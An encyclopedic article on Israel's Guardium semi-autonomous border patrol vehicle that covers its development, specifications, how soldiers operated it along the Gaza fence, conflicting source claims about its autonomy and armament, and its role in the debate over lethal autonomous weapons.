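# Guardium: Israel's Semi-Autonomous Patrol Vehicle on the Gaza Border

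## What the Guardium was and why Israel built it

The Guardium was a small driverless patrol buggy that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) ran along the Gaza Strip fence from about 2009. In 2015 the IDF planned to replace it with a larger vehicle. Its maker, G-NIUS Unmanned Ground Systems, was a joint venture of Israel's two largest defence contractors, Elbit Systems and the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). MAFAT, the Israeli Defense Ministry's research and development directorate, sponsored the work. The vehicle carried cameras, a microphone and a loudspeaker. Soldiers in a control room watched its pictures and could let it follow a stored route or drive it remotely. G-NIUS later used the Guardium name for other vehicles, so the army and the press sometimes call the original the Mark I.

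### The trouble with patrolling a fence

Israel's border with Gaza is 51 kilometres long and runs mostly through desert or semi-desert, according to *Infantry* (2008) on the military news site StrategyPage. For years, troops patrolled most of it in vehicles, and manned watchtowers covered the stretches near the gates. StrategyPage reported that attackers often struck these patrols, killed some soldiers each year and had kidnapped one in 2006, but it gave no casualty figures or source.

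A border fence has to be inspected regularly, because finding a hole or a footprint helps only if it is fresh. But if a patrol drives the same road at the same hours, anyone watching can learn when it will pass and lay a mine or position a sniper. Captain Avidav Goldstein, who commanded the Guardium unit, gave this reason for using unmanned vehicles in The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol* in late 2014. He listed the threats as snipers, tunnels, abductions, anti-tank missiles and mines. Along the southern part of the Gaza fence, he said, the army did not routinely send soldiers on patrol, because a schedule would expose them to ambush. Fixed cameras, sensors and remotely operated gun posts watched part of the ground, and unmanned vehicles made the daily rounds.

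Two years earlier, in a web article, the IDF (2012) named much the same dangers but said that infantry often patrolled alongside the Guardium. Practice may have changed in between or varied along the fence, but in either case the vehicle took the most exposed position.

According to Goldstein, a Guardium set off a mine in its first week of work. The explosion blew away a section of the fence and damaged the vehicle, but nobody died. Goldstein counted this as a mission fulfilled "in full", and it is the clearest case of the vehicle doing what the army bought it to do.

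*Israel's military shows off unmanned, armed patrol vehicle* (Friedman, 2008), an Associated Press report, described the Guardium as a machine for tedious missions, on which a human guard's attention drifts, as well as dangerous ones. A lieutenant who headed the unit in 2012 said that the vehicle also saved money, though the army published no figures with the claim. G-NIUS also had export in mind from the start. Its general manager, Erez Peled, told Friedman that the product excited armies losing many troops to threats such as roadside bombs.

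### Driving itself and deciding for itself

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A remote operator or an onboard computer can drive it, or the two can take turns. In teleoperation, a person makes each steering decision over a radio link. This keeps the driver out of danger but saves no labour, because each moving vehicle still needs one person's full attention.

A pre-programmed route eases that burden because the vehicle follows a stored path until the path ends or an operator takes over. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle for Security*, which describes an American project to build similar patrol buggies, says that one security officer can supervise many vehicles and cover far more ground if the vehicles keep to their path and avoid obstacles without help.

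The Guardium combined the two methods. G-NIUS called it "autonomous" in some announcements and "semi-autonomous" in others. The second term is more accurate, because the vehicle could follow its route and steer around some obstacles by itself, but soldiers interpreted the camera images and decided how to respond.

A separate set of terms describes who controls the use of force. With a human *in* the loop, a person must order each use of force. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can act without an order, and the person can only override it. With a human *out* of the loop, no person has a part in the decision. These terms don't depend on who is steering, so an armed vehicle could drive itself and still need a soldier's order to fire. FlightGlobal reported, in an undated article that appears to be from about 2004, that IAI's early concept for the Guardium kept an operator "in the loop for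 decision-making".

### Two prototypes and a joint venture

That article described two rival projects. IAI's Lahav unit had built and tested a surveillance vehicle, already called Guardium, intended for military bases and airports. It navigated a known area using a stored three-dimensional digital map. IAI proposed keeping it in a quick-reaction "kennel", from which it would set off if, for example, someone breached a perimeter fence.

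Elbit's vehicle, the Avidor, had competed in the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. FlightGlobal reported that it finished second after covering 11 of the course's 320 kilometres. Both companies had based their vehicles on the Tomcar, an Israeli off-road buggy.

Elbit soon changed its prototype's name from Avidor, used in 2004, to AvantGuard, according to StrategyPage (2006). Defense Update's *AvantGuard* reports that Elbit showed the vehicle at a US Army association exhibition in 2005 with a remotely controlled machine gun on top. By May 2006 the Israeli border police were testing it for some patrols, according to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2006). StrategyPage later wrote that the Guardium had grown out of AvantGuard technology. But according to the FlightGlobal article, the Guardium existed under its own name while Elbit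 was still racing the Avidor, so a simple line of descent is hard to accept. The two designs more likely developed in parallel until their owners pooled them.

Defense Update's *Guardium Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)* says the army chose the Guardium after a successful evaluation in 2005. If that date is right, the army probably evaluated IAI's own prototype, because the joint venture, G-NIUS, seems to have been founded later. In June 2008, G-NIUS described its founding as recent. In April 2016, Defense News' *G-Nius Folds From Low Interest in Unmanned Ground Systems* placed the launch nearly a decade earlier, which suggests 2006 or 2007.

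The parent companies owned G-NIUS equally and presented it as a way to combine what each had learned. G-NIUS called the vehicle it supplied to the army a third-generation design. Elbit Systems' *20-F*, its annual report for 2008 to the US securities regulator, mentions a medium-sized UGV "used mainly for border control and security missions". Public money funded much of the venture. Defense News put the ministry's research and development funding at more than 250 million shekels (about $66 million) over the life of the company, which had 30 employees when it closed. That sum covered later vehicles as well as the Guardium.

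### Why the starting year varies

Published starting dates for the Guardium run from 2007 to 2012. Most of the spread arises because writers were dating different events.

G-NIUS showed the vehicle to the Associated Press on 28 April 2008 in Ness Ziona, south of Tel Aviv. The army told Friedman that it had not yet entered service and declined to say more. Defense Update reported that the army had received a first batch by May. On 16 June, G-NIUS announced that it had delivered a first trial system and that the army was still finishing its tests. Deagel carried the release as *G-Nius Delivers the Guardium UGV to the Israel Defense Forces* (2008).

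The company's marketing claimed more than those tests supported. In the same release, G-NIUS called the Guardium the "first operationally deployed" system of its kind, and Crane (2008), in *G-NIUS Guardium UGV*, found a similar claim in a magazine advertisement from that month. G-NIUS had written in June that the Guardium "is scheduled to take part" in border missions. By October, the wording in the trade press had become "has taken part" (Australian Defence Magazine, *News Review*, 2008), although the same item gave a start date of later that year for the first operational unit.

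The unit began as a pilot in 2008. An army article from September 2012, which DefenceTalk republished as *Israel Touts Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operations* (2012), traces it to a small group of combat engineers on a one-year trial. Their vehicles "broke down constantly" and often needed rescuing, the unit's chief mechanic recalled, so the first crews had to be combat soldiers who could also do repairs. The vehicles entered everyday service gradually. This account is consistent with Globes' *Elbit Systems, IAI develop unmanned ground vehicle* (2009), which reports that the army had used the Guardium since 2008.

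The best-supported start date for the Guardium's regular patrols on the Gaza fence is 2009. The Times of Israel ties its introduction to the army's new deployment along the border after Operation Cast Lead, the Gaza war that ended in January 2009. In early 2015, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF expects UGVs robots to play ever greater roles in combat* reported that the vehicle had patrolled there for six years, which also points to 2009.

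The evidence for the other dates is weaker. Egozi's *Automated border*, an undated article apparently from 2007, reported that unmanned vehicles were already surveying the Gaza border. Egozi may have been describing trials, but the army's statement of April 2008 is evidence against regular service that early. Defense Update's *Latrun 2010* (2010) suggested a later date, reporting that the Guardium had "recently entered operational service", which may have loosely referred to the end of the years when it was prone to breakdowns.

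Some later accounts wrongly date the Guardium's introduction to December 2012. The date comes from an IDF web article of 6 December 2012, which announces that the army "has introduced" the vehicle. But the same article describes a Guardium guarding a broken fence after an attack in August 2012. Israel National News repeated much of the article's text in *'Guardium' unmanned ground vehicle patrols…* and called the Guardium new. Defense Mirror's *IDF Demonstrates Unmanned Ground Vehicle Missions* (2012) had made a similar mistake in September, reporting that the army "has begun using" the vehicle.

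Accounts differ on whether the Guardium had moved from a pilot to regular service. The army wrote that a one-year pilot had grown into daily work, but in 2016 Defense News still described the army's use of G-NIUS vehicles as a pilot programme.

### The vehicle

The Tomcar was a sensible base because the army and the border police already drove it and it handled rough ground well. G-NIUS added a robotic driving kit, a computer system to manage missions, communications, sensors and a payload of whatever equipment the task required. The company designed the kit so that engineers could move it to other vehicles. The Guardium that Goldstein showed to The Times of Israel had nine cameras, a microphone and a megaphone. G-NIUS also offered weapon mounts, but in 2012 the army described its Guardium as unarmed.

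Army Recognition's *Guardium UGV* gives the most detailed measurements, apparently from the maker's data. The vehicle was 2.95 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, and weighed 1,400 kilograms. It could carry up to 300 kilograms, according to FlightGlobal, Friedman and Defense Update. Defense Update includes the light armour over the vital systems in that limit, so an armoured vehicle could carry less other equipment, such as cameras.

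Sources disagree about speed. FlightGlobal reported that IAI's prototype had reached 80 km/h, while Army Recognition lists 50 km/h "in semi-autonomous mode". Most likely, 80 km/h was the vehicle's top speed and 50 km/h its limit when it drove itself, though Defense Update attributes the higher figure to autonomous driving. Endurance is just as uncertain. The prototype could run for 8 to 12 hours, while Army Recognition's later listing gives 24 hours to several days of continuous operation, without specifying how much of that time the vehicle would be moving.

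The 1.2-tonne load that reference pages often give for the Guardium belongs to a later model, the Guardium-LS, which G-NIUS introduced to carry supplies for infantry. The company's announcement, which Army Guide reproduces, claims that the LS can carry up to 1.2 tons of ammunition and supplies. The original buggy itself weighed only 1.4 tonnes. Army Recognition may have added to the confusion by listing 1,200 kilograms as the LS's own weight, which would make it lighter than the Mark I despite being almost half a metre longer. Someone probably entered the load as the weight.

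| | Guardium (Mark I) | Guardium-LS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.95 m | 3.42 m |
| Width and height | 1.8 m and 2.2 m | 1.8 m and 2.2 m |
| Listed weight | 1,400 kg | 1,200 kg (doubtful) |
| Load | 300 kg | up to 1.2 tons |
| Listed speed, semi-autonomous mode | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |

In April 2008 one Guardium cost about $600,000, according to Friedman. The control system raised the price to several million dollars, depending on the equipment aboard. A buyer of only one or two vehicles would therefore have spent most of the money on the control system.

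The army never seems to have had many Guardiums, though neither it nor G-NIUS gave a number in any of these accounts. Defense Update wrote in October 2010 that the army was operating "several". In 2016, Defense News described everything G-NIUS had produced for the Israeli military, including later models, as "several operational prototypes". The unit's small size also suggests there were few. In 2012 it had a single mechanic, and in late 2014 its operators worked from a small room with two chairs and four large monitors.

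## How a patrol worked and how much the vehicle did by itself

Soldiers ran the Guardium's patrols from the surveillance headquarters of the Gaza Division's southern brigade. When The Times of Israel visited in late 2014, the operators sat at a steering wheel with accelerator and brake pedals. In its December 2012 article, the IDF had also listed joysticks and monitors showing live pictures from the fence.

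### One patrol, step by step

The vehicle steered along routes loaded beforehand into its "mission profile", according to the G-NIUS release of June 2008 on Deagel. Defense Update describes planning software at the control centre that marked out the area by terrain, military doctrine and intelligence. The unit's soldiers didn't mention this software in their published interviews, so they may not have used it.

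An operator then sent the vehicle out, and it drove the stored route "like a plane on autopilot", as The Times of Israel put it. This method depends on knowing the ground in advance, so it suits a patrol road beside a fence. In AFCEA's *Israel Deploys Robot Guardians*, an undated magazine article apparently from before the joint venture, an IAI official said that engineers can map a facility's perimeter completely and that the vehicle can then travel between points using satellite positioning.

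When infantry went out too, the Guardium drove parallel to them on a path much closer to the fence. The platoon commander, Lieutenant Kai Hajbi, described this arrangement to May (2012) in *Unmanned Ground Vehicle UGV Guardium helps Israeli Army IDF to control border*, the army article that DefenceTalk also carried. The vehicle sent back pictures and sound, and its operators looked for footprints, signs of buried explosives and people creeping towards the fence.

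An operator who saw something odd could override the autopilot and drive the vehicle to the spot with the wheel and pedals. G-NIUS said the operator could also change the mission's settings while the vehicle was out, presumably without steering it by hand.

The next step depended on what the operator found, and the IDF's December 2012 article gives several examples. When someone approached the fence from Gaza, soldiers in the control room ordered the person over the loudspeaker to freeze and called ground forces. When they saw the mouth of a smuggling tunnel on the Gaza side, they warned nearby troops of a possible ambush. A footprint on the dirt path beside the fence suggested that someone had recently crossed, so they alerted the army's expert trackers, who sent a force to the area.

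In each case, the operators watched and sometimes spoke through the vehicle, while other soldiers went to the scene. Hajbi said her unit relied on infantry "to deal with hotter events".

The unit also kept vehicles on call between patrols. Hajbi said in September 2012 that its activity varied from day to day and that it was "not on a 24/7 schedule yet". In an article that December, the IDF wrote that the Guardium patrolled "around the clock". The schedule could have changed in that time, but Hajbi's account is better evidence for 2012 because she was describing her own platoon's work, while the article was publicity for a general audience.

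### The operators

By 2012 all the operators were women. Private May Krispin, an operator in 2014, told The Times of Israel that men had driven the vehicles earlier but "weren't serious". She said the men had treated the vehicles "like a PlayStation" and had occasionally driven them to petrol stations.

G-NIUS had used the same comparison as a selling point. Its general manager, Erez Peled, told Friedman in 2008 that anyone who grew up with a PlayStation could learn the controls "in seconds". The army required applicants to have a licence for both manual and automatic vehicles, then put them through a four-month course that included driving a Jeep and a Tomcar themselves. Peled was describing only the controls, and much of the job was judging what the cameras showed.

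Shifts lasted six hours, and Lieutenant Avidav, who headed the unit in 2012, wanted soldiers who could stay "glued to a screen without interruption" for that long. He was presumably the Captain Avidav Goldstein of the 2014 visit. StrategyPage reported in February 2011 that soldiers watching the fence's fixed cameras and radar worked only four hours at a time because staring at a screen is tiring. It added, without giving a source, that operators of unmanned vehicles sometimes worked similar shifts in difficult terrain.

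The Guardium took the soldier out of danger, but much of the tedium of patrolling remained, and a tired operator could still miss what the cameras showed. Friedman's report had described the vehicle as a guard that never falls asleep or lets its mind wander, but that was true only of its cameras.

### Which tasks the machine did

The maker's literature uses "autonomous" to cover steering, detection and reaction together, so the tasks of a patrol are described separately below.

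| Task | Vehicle or person | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | Person | Planning software may have helped |
| Steering along the route | Vehicle | The operator could take over at any time |
| Leaving the route for a closer look | Person | Wheel and pedals |
| Getting past obstacles | Disputed | Probably the operator, for anything serious |
| Detecting something unusual | Mainly person | The maker also offered automatic alerts |
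| Identifying it | Person | From camera pictures and sound |
| Warning someone off | Person | Through the vehicle's loudspeaker |
| Calling infantry or trackers | Person | From the control room |

In autonomous mode the Guardium could drive itself, but people still set its route, watched its pictures and decided what to do about them. Remote control, by definition, needs a human operator. Some online reference pages are therefore wrong to say that neither mode needs human interaction.

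The mistake may have come from the army's own wording. DefenceTalk's *Army of the Future* (2012), an army text from March of that year, describes the Guardium as able to patrol predetermined routes "without human intervention". That is a fair description only of the steering.

How much of a typical patrol the vehicle drove by itself is unknown, because neither the army nor G-NIUS published the share in hours or kilometres. The Times of Israel says the vehicle normally followed a stored route and was driven manually only as an exception. The IDF's December 2012 article describes only manual controls. iHLS's *Will the human stay in the UGV operation mode?*, an undated piece on an Israeli security trade site, reports that the army controlled its fleet at the time remotely from a command centre. These accounts are compatible if operators switched between stored routes and manual driving.

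#### Obstacles

Sources disagree most sharply about what happened when something blocked the path. In June 2008, G-NIUS claimed that the Guardium could detect and avoid "various types of obstacles", which it didn't name, and correct its course without an operator. The maker's sales text on Army Recognition repeats the claim, and May wrote in September 2012 that the vehicle could drive itself and respond to "obstacles and events".

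An army official later denied this, telling FoxNews.com that the Guardium "was unable to navigate obstacles by itself" (BGR, *Robot patrol*, 2016).

G-NIUS was selling the Guardium, and the official was explaining why its successor would be better, so both had something to promote. May's article supports the maker's claim that the vehicle avoided obstacles, but May might have taken it from G-NIUS. The sentence about obstacles is May's own, not a quotation from a soldier, and it resembles the sales text, in which the vehicle reacts to "unscheduled events" and avoids obstacles.

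Other evidence supports the official's account. The IAI official in AFCEA's article said that machine vision still had trouble recognising stones and potholes. In early 2015, The Jerusalem Post reported that the army planned to program future vehicles to bypass obstacles and calculate the best routes. According to BGR, even the Guardium's successor needed an operator to guide it around obstacles in 2016, which would be strange if the older vehicle already had a dependable system for avoiding them.

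The two claims can be partly reconciled if the Guardium could sense some objects and make small corrections on a prepared track, but needed an operator to find the way around anything that blocked it. "Avoid" in the maker's release and "navigate" in the official's remark would then refer to different abilities. This is a guess, and a published trial would be better evidence than any of these statements.

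Friedman reported in 2008 that the Guardium could drive through a city and handle intersections, traffic and road markings. This more ambitious claim is less credible. The IAI official had said earlier that vehicles like it could not operate independently on public roads. G-NIUS may have improved the software between the two articles, but patrolling a closed road along a fence would not have tested its ability to drive in a city.

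#### Automatic alerts

Accounts of automatic detection also differ, though nobody denied outright that the vehicle could do it. Friedman reported that the sensors alerted the operator to anything suspicious. Defense Update lists cameras with automatic target acquisition, software that picks out a possible target in the picture and keeps the camera on it. The army's text of March 2012 lists the same feature, but much of its wording closely matches Defense Update's. Both probably draw on the maker's material, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

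The unit's own soldiers, however, described operators spotting intruders themselves. In May's article, two operators scan the cameras until a red glow on the thermal picture takes human shape. Lieutenant Avidav also demanded six hours of unbroken attention, which would have been unnecessary if software had reliably flagged every intruder. The vehicles may well have had an alert function, but the army does not appear to have trusted it to replace a person watching.

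Software can alert an operator to a warm shape near a fence, but the operator still has the harder task of judging whether it is an attacker or a farmer. According to the maker's sales text, the vehicle could react to events by itself, following guidelines that its owner programmed for the site. But the army described no incident in which it did so. In all the incidents it described, a person spoke through the loudspeaker, called for help or kept watching.

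### Incidents in service

The system broke down constantly in its trial year, but according to May's article it ran "flawlessly" by September 2012. The army gave no breakdown rate for either period. By then, though, the unit's chief mechanic, First Sergeant Chen Vidal, was its only mechanic, which suggests that reliability had improved if the fleet had not shrunk.

The only recorded blast was from a mine that a Guardium set off in its first week. The evidence for it is Goldstein's late 2014 account, and the army's 2012 articles on the vehicle do not mention it.

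May's article opens with the best-known encounter. On a night patrol, the operators saw a figure approaching the fence. The vehicle's lights came on and a voice boomed from the loudspeaker. The man called out "is someone in there?" and ran. Vidal called the vehicle "a potent psychological weapon" because Palestinians did not know what it could do and found an empty, futuristic car frightening. May gives no date or place and narrates the scene in the present tense, so it may be one real event or a composite of several.

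A second case shows more clearly how a moving camera helped. A soldier watching a border protest through a fixed camera could see only the crowd. A Guardium approached from another side, and its camera showed someone behind the protesters digging in the ground. The operators alerted forces in the area. "Without the Guardium, we would have missed that," Hajbi said. The IDF's December article probably refers to the same incident when it mentions a suspect digging near the fence during riots on Nakba Day, when Palestinians commemorate their displacement in 1948.

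The vehicles also guarded gaps in the fence. After an attack from Egypt on 5 August 2012, a Guardium patrolled the area where the Israeli, Gazan and Egyptian borders meet for 80 hours, until crews could repair the fence. Hajbi said the Guardium also provided 103 consecutive hours of surveillance after a mortar round punched a hole in the fence. The army gave no date for this, but the different causes and durations suggest two separate events.

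During the Gaza war of summer 2014, the unit had less patrolling to do because combat troops filled the border area. Goldstein said that the army fitted the Guardium's remote-driving technology to some armoured personnel carriers and sent them into Gaza with supplies.

### What a 103-hour watch required

Hajbi offered the 103 hours as an example of the vehicle's usefulness. Gizmodo's *This Unmanned Patroller Guards Israeli Borders for Days on End* quoted his account accurately, but said the vehicle was designed for days of "continuous unblinking guard duty." Some reference pages now list 103 hours as the Guardium's maximum operating time.

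The 103 hours is the length of one watch. Hajbi didn't say that it ended because the vehicle ran out of fuel or failed, so the figure can't be treated as an endurance limit. She also didn't say whether a single vehicle stayed throughout, how much it drove or whether anyone refuelled it. A parked buggy with its cameras on uses far less energy than one on patrol, so even if one vehicle stayed for the whole watch, that would be little evidence of its driving range.

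Hajbi said that the watch had avoided "tying up essential infantry forces". It still tied up operators. The army did not publish their roster, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that two operators, the number in May's account of a night patrol, were on duty for the whole watch and worked the usual six-hour shifts:

- 103 hours × 2 operators = 206 operator-hours
- 206 operator-hours ÷ 6 hours per shift ≈ 34 shifts

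Staffing two seats for four shifts a day would take eight soldiers, if each worked one shift daily. With the four-hour shifts that StrategyPage reported for the fixed cameras, the same watch would take about 52 turns.

Patrols would need fewer people per vehicle if the pair watched several vehicles at once. StrategyPage wrote that the AvantGuard, Elbit's similar prototype, was meant to let two people control a dozen or more. It also reported that over a dozen Guardiums were on the Gaza and Lebanese borders in 2011. But in late 2014 The Times of Israel found the vehicles only in the southern brigade's sector, and no one from the unit described an operator handling more than one at a time. The larger saving in labour that self-driving promised therefore remains unproven, though the army could show that the vehicles let soldiers keep watch from a room instead of beside a hole in the fence.

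### The other side of the fence

Nearly all this evidence comes from the army's own articles or from officers speaking to reporters. The IDF illustrated some of its examples with images from the vehicle's cameras, including one of a woman near the fence at night, but it chose the images and wrote the captions. No Gaza resident seems to have published an account of meeting the vehicle, in English or in Arabic. Vidal's remark about the fear it caused is an Israeli soldier's impression of what Palestinians felt.

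The ground that the cameras looked over included farmland. Almeghari, a Palestinian journalist living in Gaza, wrote in about 2018 that farmers in Shuka, a village of 14,000 people, were sowing land close to the fence for the first time in 12 years. They had abandoned it in 2006 after the Israeli army invaded the area, and returned with help from the Red Cross.

OCHA, the United Nations humanitarian office, reported that Israel had never officially announced or marked the limits of the forbidden area. Residents treated the first 300 metres from the fence as off limits, although some farmed there. According to *Israel destroys Palestinian farmland in Gaza again, allegedly for security*, a report by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, the army at times kept farmers 1,000 or even 1,500 metres away. It enforced the restrictions by several means, including live fire that sometimes killed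 farmers.

To an operator, anyone walking towards the fence could look suspicious, and a person on the ground might not know how close they could get before they did. A loudspeaker warning could spare that person something worse, or it could drive a farmer off a field. May does not identify the man who ran from the Guardium or explain what he was doing there.

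## Its weapons and its place in the debate on lethal autonomous weapons

The Guardium could carry a machine gun, and the first press reports described it as armed. But in December 2012 the IDF called it "unarmed", and no reliable source reports a gun on a Mark I in service. In November 2012, campaigners had cited the vehicle in arguing for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

### What it could carry and what it did carry

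G-NIUS offered weapon mounts for the Guardium. In May 2008, StrategyPage (2008) reported that the vehicle used the same remote-controlled turret as Elbit's AvantGuard, which carried a 7.62 mm machine gun. StrategyPage was describing a new product and did not report that the army had bought the turret. A gun would have taken up part of the buggy's limited payload.

The word "armed" comes from the headline of Friedman's Associated Press report of April 2008. In the text, Friedman wrote only that the Guardium could carry "weapons like machine guns" and did not mention a gun on the vehicle G-NIUS displayed.

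The IDF's statement of December 2012 is the most direct evidence about the vehicles along the fence. It covers only that date, but accounts from other years agree with it. The equipment listed for the Guardium that Captain Goldstein showed reporters in late 2014 did not include a gun. In early 2015 The Jerusalem Post described the vehicle's six years on the border as reconnaissance. The army publicised several of the Guardium's encounters, and the vehicle did not fire a shot in any of them.

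It seems unlikely that the IDF kept quiet about a gun on the Guardium. In the same article where it called the vehicle unarmed, it announced that a larger model with a weapon on top would replace it within two years.

The Mark I may not have been able to carry everything its maker offered. In 2015 Major Lior Tarbelsi, head of the robotics division of the ground forces' weapons department, told The Jerusalem Post that the vehicle's successor could take a remote-controlled weapon, reconnaissance equipment and "additional components that cannot be fitted on the Guardium". The limit probably applied only to the additional components, since the Guardium did carry reconnaissance equipment, but Tarbelsi may have meant that it could not take the weapon either.

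### How a person would have fired the gun

A remote weapon station is a gun with its own camera on a motorised mount that a person aims and fires from somewhere else. The army published no firing procedure for the Guardium, but in 2008 StrategyPage described how similar guns worked. Software picked out a human figure in the video and alerted an operator, who decided whether the person was hostile and "worth firing on".

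A Guardium's onboard computer might have driven it to the spot, but the operator would probably have stopped the vehicle, turned the gun's camera towards the figure and perhaps given a warning over the loudspeaker. The gun would have fired only on the operator's order, sent by radio.

StrategyPage also suggested that the army could station armed Guardiums along isolated stretches of the border, where they would reach infiltrators before a human reaction team could. An unarmed vehicle that arrived first could only watch the infiltrators, broadcast messages to them and wait for the soldiers.

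Remote guns also had weaknesses. If the sensors failed to spot attackers far enough away, the attackers could destroy the gun and its cameras and leave the operators unable to see. When the US army sent SWORDS, a small robot with a machine gun, to Iraq, it learned that a child could defeat the robot by throwing a towel or sheet over it, which would have left the operator with a loaded gun and no view. A Guardium usually drove closer to the fence than the infantry did, so people could have tried similar tricks on it.

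### The press reaction in 2008

John Pike, the director of GlobalSecurity.org, a military think tank in Virginia, told Friedman that robots like the Guardium were potentially the future of ground warfare, because commanders could make them advance where human soldiers would hesitate. "They don't have fear, and they kill without compunction," Pike said, adding that with a robot "you don't have to write a condolence letter."

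Pike was talking about robots in general. A person would have fired the Guardium's gun and could have felt as much compunction as any other soldier. The point about condolence letters fits the vehicle better, since the army bought it to keep soldiers away from mines and snipers.

Pike knew of only one similar machine in operation, a South Korean robot on the border with North Korea. This was probably the SGR-A1, which carried a gun but stayed in one place. The Guardium, by contrast, was mobile and had no reported weapon in service.

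Two days later, the technology site The Inquirer turned the remark into a headline, *Military robot kills without compunction*. In the article, Farrell (2008) wrote that the Guardium "will carry machine guns", whereas Friedman had written that it could. Farrell mentioned the distant control centre but found it "more scary" that the vehicle could patrol "without having to phone home". He left out Friedman's explanation that its sensors alerted an operator, who could take over at any time. These changes made the Guardium, which the army had not yet put into service, sound much more like a machine that killed on its own.

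### *Losing Humanity*

The Guardium entered the policy debate mainly through *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report published in November 2012 by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention. It included weapons whose human supervisors had too little time or information to supervise them properly.

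Such weapons did not yet exist, so Human Rights Watch looked for machines that might lead to them. It discussed the Guardium under the heading "Other Precursors to Fully Autonomous Weapons", together with sentry guns, experimental combat aircraft and drone swarms. In the text it used the more cautious phrase "potential precursors".

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. All three categories describe robots that select targets and deliver force. The Guardium on the Gaza fence delivered no force, so strictly it fit none of them. With a remotely fired gun, it would have been an in-the-loop weapon. It would have been an on-the-loop weapon only if it had software that could open fire unless an operator intervened, and no account of the vehicle describes such software.

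The evidence for greater autonomy came from a brochure in which G-NIUS advertised "autonomous mission execution" and repeated its claim that the vehicle could react to unscheduled events by itself. Human Rights Watch noted that the brochure also listed control terminals, which implied some human oversight.

"React" could mean switching on a light, driving towards a noise or opening fire, and G-NIUS did not specify which in the passages that Human Rights Watch quoted. The brochure is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but not of what the army used. Human Rights Watch quoted no soldier from the unit, although the army had published an account of the operators' work two months before the report. The IDF's statement that the vehicle was unarmed appeared a few weeks too late to be included.

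Human Rights Watch acknowledged that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force in all the systems it had described, so none was fully autonomous, though they were "moving rapidly in that direction". It also called human oversight of these systems "minimal". That may have been true of a swarm of aircraft under one controller, but the Guardium's operators made every decision about the people they saw.

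Three other well-known works on military robots do not mention the Guardium. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) is a study for the US Navy that surveyed the robots then in use. *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) is an early call to restrict or ban such weapons. *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a survey written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, includes another Israeli system from the same fence. The Guardium's reputation as an early "killer robot" seems to rest mainly on the press coverage of 2008 and one paragraph from Human Rights Watch.

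### Two armed sentries that did not move

The other system was Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli arms company Rafael. It is a fortified post that houses a remote weapon station behind folding shields. Human Rights Watch reported that it had a heavy machine gun with a "kill zone" of about 1 to 1.5 kilometres. When sensors along the border detect movement, the gun's camera turns towards it and a soldier in a distant control room examines the picture. According to Slijper, a commander has to verify the target before the operator acts.

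South Korea's SGR-A1 worked similarly on the border with North Korea, where the army installed some for testing in 2010. It detected people by heat and motion and carried a machine gun and a grenade launcher.

| | Guardium (Mark I) | Sentry Tech | SGR-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could move | Yes | No | No |
| Weapon in service | None reported | 12.7 mm machine gun | 5.56 mm machine gun and 40 mm grenade launcher |
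| Who decided to fire | No weapon to fire | A soldier in a control room | A soldier, though some sources report an automatic mode |

Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire automatically. Lin and colleagues wrote that either a soldier or the robot could fire the gun, and Slijper also listed an "unsupervised mode". Human Rights Watch wrote that the sentry could not fire without a human command, but cited an engineering journal that had reported an automatic mode. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the SGR-A1 could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control. Some of these writers may have been describing what the machine could do and others how soldiers used it. None reported that it had fired by itself.

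Sentry Tech's makers and users were more open about the possibility of removing human control. An Israeli division commander told Defense News that, "at least in the initial phases of deployment", the army would have to keep "the man in the loop". Slijper cited sources at Rafael who said the company was developing a version that could shoot without human intervention.

Although both sentries were stationary, they were closer to lethal autonomous weapons than the Guardium was, because each already had a loaded gun and software that could find a person to aim it at. A soldier still had to decide whether to fire, which was the remaining safeguard.

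### Was the Guardium a precursor?

The case for calling the Guardium a lethal autonomous weapon starts from the features it already had. It could follow a route by itself, its maker advertised cameras that could pick out and track a possible target, and it had a mount for a gun. An engineer would still have needed to add a gun and software to link it to the cameras. SIPRI included 195 unarmed systems in its 2017 database of 381 military systems with autonomous functions, partly because someone could later add weapons or autonomous targeting to them.

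International law requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Human Rights Watch wanted them to check robots that might later carry weapons too, because governments are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have invested in it. It cited the American Predator drone, whose armed version US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review because the drone and its missile had each passed a separate review. An army could make the same argument about adding a standard gun mount to a patrol vehicle like the Guardium.

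An unarmed vehicle can also help soldiers use their weapons. The Guardium's operators could call ground forces to a person they had seen, and the army sometimes used live fire near the fence. No account links a Guardium sighting to a shooting, but the vehicle was part of a system that could lead to one. How operators judged the people they saw therefore matters, though it matters just as much with fixed cameras.

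The main objection is that following a route and selecting a target are different abilities. Following a stored route depends on locating the vehicle, and a better driving computer doesn't help a weapon identify who is in front of it. SIPRI said that most military navigation of this kind was arguably not truly autonomous, because the machine merely follows coordinates that a person has entered. It also found that sentry guns could recognise a target as human but could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. Recognition software has improved since 2017, but a clearer image of a man walking towards a fence still doesn't show his intent.

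Developers sometimes add human control to a weapon. DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to carry out every step by itself, including firing. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can shoot. According to DODAAM, all its customers at the time of SIPRI's study used that mode.

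The Guardium would also fall outside the definition that campaigners now use. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing "rather than human inputs". An operator would have fired a Mark I's gun remotely, and the unarmed version was even further from meeting the definition.

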